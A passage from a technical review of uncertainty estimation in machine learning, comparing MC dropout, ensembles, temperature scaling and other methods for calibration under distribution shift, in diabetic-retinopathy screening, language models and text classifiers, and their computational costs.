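The clearest practical test of MC dropout is in screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. A program grades photographs of the retina and sends a doctor the ones it is least certain about. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, trained 50-layer networks on photographs from the United States and tested them on 2,929 from India, taken of different patients with different equipment. MC dropout used five forward passes, and the ensemble had three networks.

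The table shows accuracy on the photographs that the program keeps. If the program's uncertainty estimates are useful, this accuracy should rise as it refers more of the doubtful cases.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.6% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
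| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 92.7% |

On US photographs, MC dropout was the best of these methods, with an error rate of 1.9% on the 30% of predictions it was most confident about. On Indian photographs, the error rate was 11.8%, or about 100 of the 880 cases that no doctor would have checked. Referring cases at random would have left it at 13.2%, so sending the least confident 70% to a doctor barely lowered the error rate among the rest. Variational inference was the least accurate method in both countries, but its uncertainty estimates were the most useful in India.

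Band and colleagues also report the AUC, here the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy one. On Indian photographs, MC dropout's AUC fell from 94.0% with no referrals to 65.3% on the remaining photographs after it referred the most uncertain 70%. Very high referral rates can themselves lower the AUC, because the program starts to refer cases that it would confidently get right, but the same rate raised the AUC on US photographs from 91.4% to 97.4%. With no referrals, the AUC was higher on the Indian photographs than on the US ones, so that comparison alone would not have revealed a problem with the move.

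MC dropout did much better when the disease was more severe than in training. The networks were trained on photographs showing no more than moderate disease and then graded 3,524 severe cases. MC dropout got 86.4% of them right, compared with 74.4% for the plain network and 74.5% for the ensemble. After half the cases went to a doctor, its accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 93.2% for the plain network and 89.8% for the ensemble. Every eye in this test was diseased, so a method that leans towards diagnosing disease has an advantage, and severe cases show stronger versions of signs already present in the training photographs. The uncertainty estimates failed under the change of country, which altered the look of the photographs themselves.

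Band and colleagues chose the settings for the results above using US data alone. Also using only 733 labelled photographs from the shifted Indian data to choose the settings, without training on them, significantly improved both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates on Indian photographs.

MC dropout's uncertainty can also rise too little when the input changes drastically. For *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021), researchers trained networks to estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray and rescaled the uncertainty estimates to calibrate them. On X-rays with moderately altered contrast, MC dropout performed comparably to a five-network ensemble. On images of breast tissue, for which a bone age makes no sense, MC dropout's uncertainty rose only slightly, while the ensemble's rose more.

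Methods designed to respond to an input's distance from the training data can also fail under distribution shift. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, added a final layer of this type to RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal photographs. On the dataset used for training, ECE was 0.029 and the model missed 3 of 154 diseased eyes. On a second dataset, ECE was 0.217 and it missed 616 of 844. Referring the most uncertain 20% still left 519 missed cases. The second dataset was harder but could still be classified, since an ordinary softmax layer trained on it reached 79% accuracy with an ECE of 0.022. Mardhani did not test MC dropout.

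A hospital also can't rely on calibration measured on its own data to choose a method for use elsewhere. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compared seven calibration methods on eight models that combine images and text. The ranking by ECE on familiar data did little to predict the ranking on shifted data. For most models grading retinal photographs, the two rankings were unrelated or partly reversed. Lehmann and colleagues found the same with satellite encoders. At the third level of cloud, the correlation between the clear and cloudy ECE rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

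### Evidence from systems in use

All of these studies used stored datasets. None followed a program while doctors, drivers or programmers relied on its confidence, and Mardhani states that the retinal work is not a clinical deployment study. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence of how often overconfidence leads to harm in practice, or whether MC dropout prevents that harm.

Accident reports alone do not fill this gap. Li and colleagues mention a fatal crash in May 2016 in which a deployed assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Their account includes no confidence score, so we can't tell from it whether a better uncertainty estimate would have triggered a warning.

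Calibration is also harder to measure in daily use than in a benchmark. If a screening program clears a patient with high confidence and no doctor looks at the photograph, the correct answer may stay unknown for years. The cases with the highest confidence are then the least likely to be labeled, although they are the ones that would reveal overconfidence. A clinic could address this by having doctors grade a random sample of the cleared cases.

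Developers often don't publish even the simpler measurements on stored data. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that present pretrained models for satellite and aerial images, and none reported ECE, a Brier score or any other measure of calibration.

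## Experiments on language models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step softmax gives a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities don't measure the chance that the finished answer is right, so researchers have to construct a confidence score for the whole answer. How overconfident a model looks depends partly on which score they choose.

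### Confidence in a written answer

Token probabilities require no extra computation, because the model already computes them while writing. The usual summary is their geometric mean, which does not penalise long answers. If the four tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.87. Because the mean measures how likely the wording was, it is lower when a model could equally well write "Paris" or "It is Paris" and splits its probability between these two correct answers. A wrong answer can also get a very high probability if it follows naturally from a mistake earlier in the text.

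A model can state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "very high", which avoids the problem that an answer's probability depends on how it is worded. A related method asks the model whether its answer is true and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Another method samples several answers and measures how often they agree, which requires a rule for deciding when two answers match. Numbers are easy to compare, but for free text another model has to judge whether the answers mean the same thing. Measuring agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

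Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) compared these scores in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, using nine open reasoning models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Here, AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

| Score | ECE, mathematics | ECE, question answering | AUROC, all tasks |
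|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 | 65.5% |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.147 | 0.445 | 62.2% |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 63.5% |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 0.037 | 0.144 | 83.6% |

Agreement was clearly the best score, but it required 100 extra answers per question. It does less well on harder questions. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B on a set of difficult reasoning problems. Several agreement-based scores separated right answers from wrong ones little better than guessing, and drawing more samples did not help. The same scores worked on easy questions with short answers.

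### What counts as a shift

The training text of a large language model covers so many subjects that few questions are wholly unlike it. Developers rarely publish this text, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included a given question. Researchers therefore define shift relative to a smaller dataset whose contents they know, such as the examples used to fine-tune a model or calibrate its confidence. Testing on another task, language or subject then counts as a shift, as does testing on harder questions of the same kind. These tests show whether the fine-tuning or calibration still works on new data, but not how a model behaves on questions that its original training never covered.

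### Overconfidence on hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, most of them commercial, and preregistered its main analyses. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, answering 58.6% correctly. On science and reading questions, which they answered very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

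These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test in which only the difficulty varies. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states how likely the prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. If confidence changes only about half as much as the true probability, any shift that makes questions harder will push a model towards overconfidence.

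The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test than the six ordinary chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and their average confidence of 53.5% was slightly below their score of 54.2%. The overall overconfidence of nine points may therefore not apply to current frontier models, which are newer than all 11 models tested.

Later models still had the problem on hard questions. Hayes and colleagues collected 1,953 answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 on benchmarks chosen partly because strong models often fail them. About half the answers were right. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.299 and was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 61% of the time.

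### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Part of the overconfidence comes from how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it to follow requests, usually in a chat format that marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format by running instruction-tuned models with and without the format. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

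| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning accounted for most of the increase in ECE, and the chat format added a little. The increase varied widely between models. Between the first and last versions, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma model.

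The researchers then placed each of the four answer options in either the assistant's message or the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was in that answer. Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's message, by 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of "True", by 18 when stated as a percentage, and by 27 when stated as a phrase. (The abstract gives the largest difference as 26%.) When confidence was stated as a phrase, the difference was 46 points for one Qwen3 model and under 3 for the largest Llama model.

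The researchers inserted all four options as the model's "own" answers, three of them wrong, so the model had not necessarily chosen them. The extra confidence therefore came from where the answer appeared in the conversation. As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, which lowered average ECE by 0.098 to 0.261, depending on how they asked. The same change could push confidence too low on easy questions like those where Michael and colleagues found underconfidence.

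### Moving a correction to new questions

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured how well a fitted temperature transfers between two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard. Llama 3.1 8B answered 35% of the GSMHard problems correctly, and the token probabilities of its final answers had an ECE of 0.622, which implies an average confidence of about 97%. A temperature fitted on GSMHard cut this ECE to 0.091, but one fitted on GSM8K cut it only to about 0.54. The temperature fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to about 0.38.

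The two temperatures, 1.82 and 2.37, are not very far apart. The large effect probably comes from the size of the vocabulary. Softmax runs over many thousands of tokens, so a slightly higher temperature moves a lot of probability to unsuitable ones. Transfer between models could be worse still. Applying a temperature of 3.90, fitted to a Qwen3 model, to Llama 3.1 on the easier problems raised ECE to 0.82. That equals Llama's accuracy on those problems, so its confidence must have fallen almost to zero.

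Zollo and colleagues tested transfer with a method that corrects confidence scores without needing the right answers. For each calibration question, the model writes two answers, and the researchers record a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. One pair is weak evidence about a single question, but the average over many questions with similar scores shows how often answers with that score recur. The method fits a rising step curve from the score to this average and uses it to correct later scores, so a new question needs only one answer. The score can come from the token probabilities or from a small predictor trained on the network's internal state.

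| Score | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | Questions, same set | Questions, other set | Maths, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Corrected token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Corrected learned score | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement with 100 answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

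The figures are average ECEs, and "same" and "other" show whether the test questions come from the same set as those used for the correction. Raw token probabilities and agreement use no calibration data, so their ECEs hardly change between the two. Correcting the token probabilities more than halved ECE on the same mathematics set, but made it worse than no correction on another mathematics set. The learned score did better than the corrected probabilities on the other set, but it reduced ECE only slightly there.

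Both corrections helped across languages. The researchers split eight languages into two groups, such as Romance languages and the rest, then calibrated on one group and tested on the other. The languages included Arabic, Russian and Indonesian, but none with very little written text. The model might be much less accurate on such languages.

Training can also change the confidence a model states. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The reward for each is 1 − (p − t)², where p is the stated confidence and t is a target. For the first confidence, t is the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that are right. For the second, t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the first target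 is 0.75 for all eight, while the second is 1 for the six right answers and 0 for the two wrong ones.

This training method cut the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on mathematics by 52.5% compared with the best method that uses a single confidence. It had a lower ECE and Brier score than the other training methods on graduate-level science questions and trivia, and was competitive on a third set of short factual questions. Matching each confidence to its own target helped most on these unfamiliar tasks. These results compare training methods, so they don't show that the stated confidence was accurate enough to rely on outside mathematics.

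Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned a separate 8-billion-parameter model to read a question and another model's answer, then estimate the chance that the answer is right. The training answers came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. AUROC was 86.2% on new answers from the same models and averaged 81.4% on answers from 13 other models, including GPT-6 Astra. Calibration worsened more than AUROC. ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30 for four open models that were not in the training data, compared with 0.13 for models that were. A correction fitted on 100 labelled answers from each new model reduced ECE to between 0.05 and 0.08.

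### MC dropout in text classifiers

MC dropout is simplest to try on language with a classifier, where it works just as it does for images. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested it on BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters that developers still fine-tune for classification. The tasks were to determine whether a passage answers a question, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. The table shows ECE on familiar data.

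| Method | Answerable question | Sentence inference | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| MC dropout, 5 passes | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.039 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

MC dropout usually reduced ECE, but temperature scaling reduced it far more on every task. Dropout did little to improve the ranking of predictions by confidence. With the least confident predictions set aside, the average error among the rest changed from 0.319 to 0.315 on the answerability task and from 0.145 to 0.148 on sentence inference.

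To test shift, the researchers used sentence pairs from kinds of writing that were missing from the training data. On these pairs, ten dropout passes lowered ECE from 0.056 to 0.033, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.021. But accuracy was higher on the new pairs (74.6%) than on the familiar ones (71.6%), so this shift did not create the loss of accuracy that usually causes overconfidence. MC dropout lowered ECE by about 0.022 on both sets, with no sign that it responded to the new writing.

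The main method in *UAT-LITE* works inside the network, reducing the influence of tokens whose internal values vary a lot between dropout passes. Its average ECE over the three tasks was 0.096, against 0.089 for plain MC dropout with ten passes. It was also slow, taking 1,427 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 texts with ten passes, 22.7 times as long as the 63 milliseconds for a single ordinary pass. Temperature scaling added less than a millisecond.

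Using dropout at inference can also reduce accuracy. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 small transformers to judge whether an answer to a factual question, or the continuation of an everyday scene, was right. They then ran 100 passes per example at a dropout rate of 0.1. Ten of the 19 models were less accurate with dropout. The paper's abstract describes this as severe degradation, but the losses varied widely. The five largest were 24, 15, 10, 6 and 4 percentage points.

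Accuracy fell by only about 1.4 points on average across all 19 models, so some of the others must have improved. The two models that lost the most accuracy fell to about 49% and 50%, no better than guessing between two options. This is surprising because such models normally use this dropout rate in training. However, each model was trained only once, so different models might fail in a repeat, and the test set had just 200 examples.

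Caiado and Hahsler also departed from normal MC dropout by scoring each pass separately and averaging the accuracies. MC dropout averages the probabilities before scoring, which can cancel some of the errors of individual passes. The study did not measure calibration, but it found that heavy dropout, at a rate of 0.6, cut accuracy on factual questions from 79% to 53% while barely affecting the everyday scenes. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that reasoning is more robust to dropout than memory. However, average accuracy on the scenes was about 50% at every dropout rate, including zero, so it had little room to fall.

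The largest of the 19 models in this study had 355 million parameters, and most date from 2018 to 2021. The accuracy losses are a good reason to check accuracy before using MC dropout on a small fine-tuned classifier, but they are weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

### MC dropout in generated answers

Ma and colleagues adapted MC dropout to models that write out a solution. They had the model generate its reasoning and answer once with dropout off, then ran that fixed text through the network several times with dropout on. They used mutual information to measure how much the passes disagreed at each token of the final answer. A fixed formula turned the disagreement into a score between 0 and 1, with more disagreement giving a lower score.

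The method did best on the hard problems. The table compares its ECE on GSMHard with that of the final answer's token probabilities. The last column shows the ECE of those probabilities after correction with a curve fitted on labelled answers from the same set.

| Model | Accuracy | Token probabilities | MC dropout | Corrected token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
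| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 8B | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.188 | 0.077 |

MC dropout had the lowest ECE of the six uncorrected scores for all five models. The passes were about equally certain but favoured different tokens, so their disagreement contained information that a single pass did not. On the two easier problem sets, MC dropout came first in only one of ten cases. Averaging the token probabilities over the whole solution, which takes no extra passes, usually did better there.

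The researchers had to search for a dropout rate for each model and dataset. A higher rate produces more disagreement between passes and therefore lower scores, so choosing the rate is similar to choosing a temperature. Some of the improvement on GSMHard may come from this choice, and not because disagreement between passes separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone with labelled answers for tuning could also use them to correct the token probabilities directly, which gave a lower ECE for four of the five models. Without labels, there would be little basis for setting the rate on an unfamiliar task.

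Hayes and colleagues found no benefit from MC dropout in their network for judging other models' answers. Its AUROC, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 85.9% with either one pass or five. The test used familiar data, and AUROC does not measure calibration.

### Possible reasons for the weak results

Large language models are commonly pretrained without dropout, because they see most of their text only once or a few times and have less opportunity to memorise it. Switching units off at test time may then add little more than noise, as it may have done in Li's experiment on code completion. The lack of dropout in training would also fit the trouble that Ma and colleagues had with the dropout rate, since they had no rate from training to guide them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's standard training includes dropout at a rate of 0.1,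 and Hossain and colleagues still found temperature scaling much more effective.

Hayes and colleagues attribute their result to low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices added to each layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the frozen matrix has 16.8 million weights, while the added pair has about 262,000 at the rank of 32 they used, or 1.6% as many. If dropout acts only on the added part, as it normally does in this kind of training, most of the computation is the same in every pass and the outputs can differ only a little.

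That is plausible, but the network learned to judge answers through the added matrices, so disturbing even this small number of weights could change its output a great deal. A direct test would be to fine-tune all the weights of the same network with dropout and see whether the disagreement between passes becomes more useful.

The computation required limits how fully anyone can apply the method to generated text. A model writes a 500-token solution in 500 consecutive steps, so five complete solutions under dropout take 2,500 steps. Processing a finished solution is much faster because the network can handle all its tokens in one pass. Ma and colleagues kept the text fixed and needed about five such passes, after which the measured disagreement levelled off.

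Keeping the text fixed saves computation, but it can make the passes agree on a wrong answer. If the fixed text contains the line "12 × 15 = 170, so the total is", nearly every pass will continue with 170. Disagreement about the final tokens doesn't show whether the model would have reasoned differently on another attempt, but sampling several complete answers does, even without dropout.

Sampling also works through a commercial interface, whereas MC dropout requires access to the network itself. The dropout experiments here used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Only the companies that hold the weights of frontier models could run the same test on them.

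## Measurements of what MC dropout costs

Gal and Ghahramani wrote that MC dropout does not increase computational complexity, and that its running time is the same as ordinary dropout's because the passes can run concurrently. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) reviewed 53 papers, mostly on electrical signals from the heart, brain, eyes and muscles. They instead describe MC dropout as computationally demanding and warn of a 100-fold increase in the computation needed for each prediction.

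The two accounts refer to different quantities. Gal and Ghahramani's constant time refers to latency, the time from input to answer, on hardware with spare capacity. The 100-fold increase is in total computation, which grows in proportion to the number of passes T, however the software schedules them. A change that reduces latency may leave memory and energy use the same or increase them.

Suppose a vision network takes 25 ms per pass and a camera delivers 30 frames a second, or one every 33 ms. One pass finishes before the next frame arrives, but twenty passes in sequence take 500 ms, during which 15 new frames arrive. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.35 m during one pass and 6.9 m during twenty. Running the twenty passes in parallel on twenty processors would reduce the latency to about 25 ms, but would still take twenty times the computation of a single pass.

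### Computation and storage

Ovadia and colleagues list the costs of their methods as formulas. Let m be the computation or storage that the whole network needs, and d the computation of its last layer alone. With k passes or ensemble members, the costs per input are:

- MC dropout: computation km, storage m.
- Deep ensemble: computation km, storage km.
- Last-layer dropout: computation m + (k − 1)d, storage m.
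- Temperature scaling: computation m, storage m, plus the one-off cost of running the network on the held-out examples.

MC dropout stores only one network because every pass uses the same weights. The software doesn't have to store the masks either, since it can recreate them from a random seed. The formulas don't count the computation needed to draw the masks.

The table applies them to a 50-layer image network, which needs roughly 4 billion multiplications per image and has about 25 million weights. The last layer accounts for about 2 million of each. The numbers of forward passes and ensemble members come from the 2019 benchmark.

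| Method | Multiplications per image | Weights stored |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, with or without temperature scaling | 4 billion | 25 million |
| Last-layer dropout, 128 passes | 4.3 billion | 25 million |
| Deep ensemble, 10 networks | 40 billion | 250 million |
| MC dropout, 128 passes | 512 billion | 25 million |

In that benchmark, MC dropout used almost 13 times as much computation per image as the ensemble that usually beat it. If the number of dropout passes equaled the number of ensemble members, the two methods would need the same computation per image, and MC dropout would need less storage and training.

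Last-layer dropout adds only about 6% to the computation of a single pass, even with 128 repeats. Wherever dropout is placed, the layers before the first dropout layer need to run only once, which gives the same kind of saving. But last-layer dropout did little to reduce overconfidence in the 2019 benchmark.

### Batching on idle and busy processors

A graphics processor carries out many operations at once, and a single small image may leave most of it idle. Software can then put T copies of the image in one batch, apply a different dropout mask to each, and process them all in little more time than one copy would take.

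Suppose the processor can handle up to 20 images in one 25 ms run. With one camera, 20 masked copies of the frame fit in one run, so latency stays at 25 ms. With 20 cameras, ordinary prediction already uses the full capacity of a run. Twenty copies of each frame make 400 inputs, which take 20 runs and 500 ms. The constant-time claim holds in the one-camera case because ordinary prediction leaves most of the processor's capacity unused.

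In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) timed ordinary networks, without dropout passes, on a Cortex-A76, a small ARM processor for embedded devices. A fully connected network took 0.071 ms for a batch of 10 images and 0.230 ms for 100, only 3.2 times as long for ten times the work. A small convolutional network took 0.347 ms and 3.131 ms, a factor of 9. Batching would therefore save much of the extra time that repeated passes take in the fully connected network, but hardly any in the convolutional one.

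Software overhead can also inflate the measured time of repeated passes. Klein timed a variational network that drew 30 random sets of weights for each input, so it repeated passes much as MC dropout does. On an older ARM processor, the fully connected version took 735 ms for 10 images and 775 ms for 100. Ten times as many images added only 5% to the time, so nearly all of that time must have been fixed overhead.

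An ordinary network of the same design took 4.59 ms for 10 images as compiled code, and 0.186 ms after automatic tuning for that processor. Prediction with 30 samples was about 160 times slower than the compiled version and nearly 4,000 times slower than the tuned one, though 30 passes alone would account for only a factor of 30. The sampled network ran in Pyro, a general library for probabilistic models, apparently without the compiler's optimisations. Some of the large slowdowns that users report may have a similar cause, so a reported slowdown is hard to interpret without knowing the number of passes and the software used.

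### Measured prediction and training times

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues timed MC dropout on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The table shows how long each method took to process a full test set, with five dropout passes or five ensemble members. In the last four tasks, the network labels every pixel of an image.

| Task | Single pass | MC dropout | Slowdown from MC dropout | Ensemble |
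|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.83 s | 13.66 s | 4.8 times | 13.27 s |
| Roads in aerial images | 1.52 s | 4.46 s | 2.9 times | 4.25 s |
| Blood vessels in the retina | 24.30 s | 140.43 s | 5.8 times | 135.11 s |
| Liver scans | 10.98 s | 55.78 s | 5.1 times | 54.47 s |
| Nerve tissue under a microscope | 9.22 s | 52.90 s | 5.7 times | 49.42 s |

Five passes took about five times as long as one in most of these tasks, so concurrency saved no visible time. This is to be expected when a processor has a whole test set to work through and little spare capacity. Gal and Ghahramani's claim could still hold for a single image on an idle processor, but these measurements didn't include that case.

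The roads are an exception, probably because some work, such as loading the images, happens only once however many passes follow. If that work takes 0.785 s and each pass takes 0.735 s, one pass comes to 1.52 s and five to 4.46 s, exactly as measured. It is less clear why some slowdowns are above five. Drawing the masks takes time, and MC dropout was 2% to 7% slower than the ensemble in every task. But the masks can't be the whole explanation, because the ensemble also took more than five times as long as a single pass on the retinal and nerve-tissue images.

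The same researchers varied the number of passes only for their own method, which picks activation functions at random. One, three, five and ten passes over the CIFAR-10 test set took 3.11, 7.06, 11.06 and 20.99 s. These times are very close to a fixed 1.1 s plus 2.0 s per pass. MC dropout repeats passes in the same way, so its running time should grow similarly.

MC dropout is much faster to train than an ensemble because it trains only one network, using ordinary dropout. One round of training on CIFAR-10 took 40.1 s for the plain network and 41.0 s for the dropout network. On the other tasks, dropout increased training time by between 0.2% and 16%. An ensemble took between 3.7 and 5.8 times as long to train as a single network.

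These are times per round, and dropout can need more rounds. Gal and Ghahramani found that dropout takes longer to converge, so they trained their final regression models ten times as long as those in the search for good settings. Training was still fast for a Bayesian method. On the ship engine data it took 95 s, or 276 s including the search, compared with 220 s for one of the specialised methods they tested against.

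Whether an ensemble saves time overall compared with MC dropout depends on how many predictions it makes. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues trained every method for 200 rounds, so on CIFAR-10 the ensemble needed about 8.5 hours more than a single network. If MC dropout used 50 passes instead of five, and prediction time grew in proportion, it would take 137 s per 10,000 images, compared with 13 s for an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble would then make up its extra training time after about 2.5 million images, which is less than a day of video at 30 frames a second. (The paper's text gives a lower training time for the ensemble than its table does, which would reduce the figure to 2 million.) If MC dropout used only five passes, the ensemble would save almost no time per prediction and might never make up the extra training time.

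### Spreading the passes over several processors

*Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (Özdemir, Streit and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the constant-time idea, although it measured training rather than prediction. Its method divides the random samples among graphics processors. With 16 samples and four processors, each processor runs four samples on the same batch of data, and the processors then combine their results.

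In the most relevant test, the researchers increased the number of samples together with the number of processors and measured

efficiency = time for n samples on one processor / time for p × n samples on p processors.

An efficiency of 100% means that the running time is constant. At 80%, the larger job takes 1.25 times as long.

Researchers applied MC dropout to a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which predicted Germany's electricity use over the next six hours. Efficiency fell sharply beyond four processors, because each had so little arithmetic to do that communication took up much of the time. Larger networks were more efficient, but they were variational networks and did not use MC dropout. An image transformer's efficiency stayed close to 100% as the number of samples rose from one to 16. The efficiency of a weather model with more than 200 million parameters stayed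 above 90% on up to four processors and was 80% on eight.

Prediction should lose less time to communication than training does, although Özdemir and colleagues did not time it. During prediction the processors only need to share their outputs, whereas during training they have to synchronize an update for every weight after each batch.

The mean is easy to combine across processors, but averaging the processors' standard deviations gives the wrong answer. Suppose one processor's two passes give forest probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another's give 0.1 and 0.1. Each processor's standard deviation is zero, but the standard deviation over all four passes is 0.4. If each processor sends its sum and sum of squares, we can compute the exact value.

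Running passes concurrently on one processor takes more memory than running them in sequence, because the processor must hold the intermediate values of every copy at once. Sequential passes need working memory for only one pass, plus running totals for the mean and the spread. Training needs more memory still, because the processor must keep the intermediate values until it has computed the update. For the weather model, a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could fit only one input and two samples. Variational networks store a mean and a spread for every weight, so a dropout network of the same size would need somewhat less memory.

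### How many passes are enough

With a limited number of passes, the average depends partly on which masks happened to come up. If the probability of a class varies between passes with standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is

s / √T.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many passes. The table shows this for a spread of 0.1, along with the total time for sequential passes at 25 ms each.

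| Passes | Standard error | Time | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 | 125 ms | Sarhangzadeh and colleagues, most experiments |
| 10 | 0.032 | 250 ms | Gal and Ghahramani, as a reasonable estimate |
| 50 | 0.014 | 1.25 s | Recommended number, according to de Jong and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.5 s | Gal and Ghahramani, rotated digit |
| 128 | 0.009 | 3.2 s | Ovadia and colleagues, photographs and advertisements |
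| 300 | 0.006 | 7.5 s | Ovadia and colleagues, handwritten digits |

Ovadia and colleagues used only five passes for text. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, they found that more passes improved MC dropout's Brier score, but the gains shrank beyond about five. The number of passes made little difference for last-layer dropout.

A short calculation explains the flattening. For any one image, the expected Brier score after T passes is

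score with unlimited passes + V / T,

where V is the variance between passes, summed over the classes. Five passes remove 80% of the part due to sampling, ten remove 90% and 128 remove 99%. If two classes each have a spread of 0.1, V is 0.02. Going from one pass to five then improves the score by 0.016, and going from five to 128 improves it by less than 0.004.

The number of passes needed also depends on the input. When the spread is 0.1, it takes about 16 passes to be 95% sure that the average is within 0.05 of its long-run value. When the passes split evenly between near-certainty for one class and near-certainty for another, the spread is 0.5 and it takes about 380. A fixed number of passes therefore gives the noisiest estimates for inputs whose predictions vary most between masks, which should include unfamiliar inputs.

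Using too few passes can also add overconfidence. Suppose that, for a given input, half of all dropout masks give forest a probability of 1 and the other half give water a probability of 1. With unlimited passes, the confidence would be 0.5. With five passes, the most even split possible is three to two, so the confidence is at least 0.6, and it averages 0.69 over many repetitions. The average falls to 0.62 with ten passes and 0.54 with 100.

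Measuring the spread takes more passes than measuring the average. The usual variance formula divides by the number of passes, T, and Sarhangzadeh and colleagues prove that the result is on average (T − 1)/T of the true variance. Their proof is for random activations, but it also applies to MC dropout because it requires only independent passes. With five passes, the variance is on average 20% too low. Multiplying by T/(T − 1) corrects this bias but not the random error. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from five passes is typically off by about 35%, and one from 50 passes by about 10%. Five passes may therefore be plenty for an averaged probability but too few for a rule that sends an image to a doctor when the spread exceeds some limit.

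None of this removes the miscalibration that distribution shift causes. In the earlier example of foggy images, running a million passes would give a more precise estimate of the averaged confidence but leave it 0.29 above the accuracy. Grefsrud and colleagues found that none of the deep-learning methods they tested, including MC dropout, consistently gave uncertainties that reflected the lack of data for OOD inputs.

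### Energy and patient monitoring

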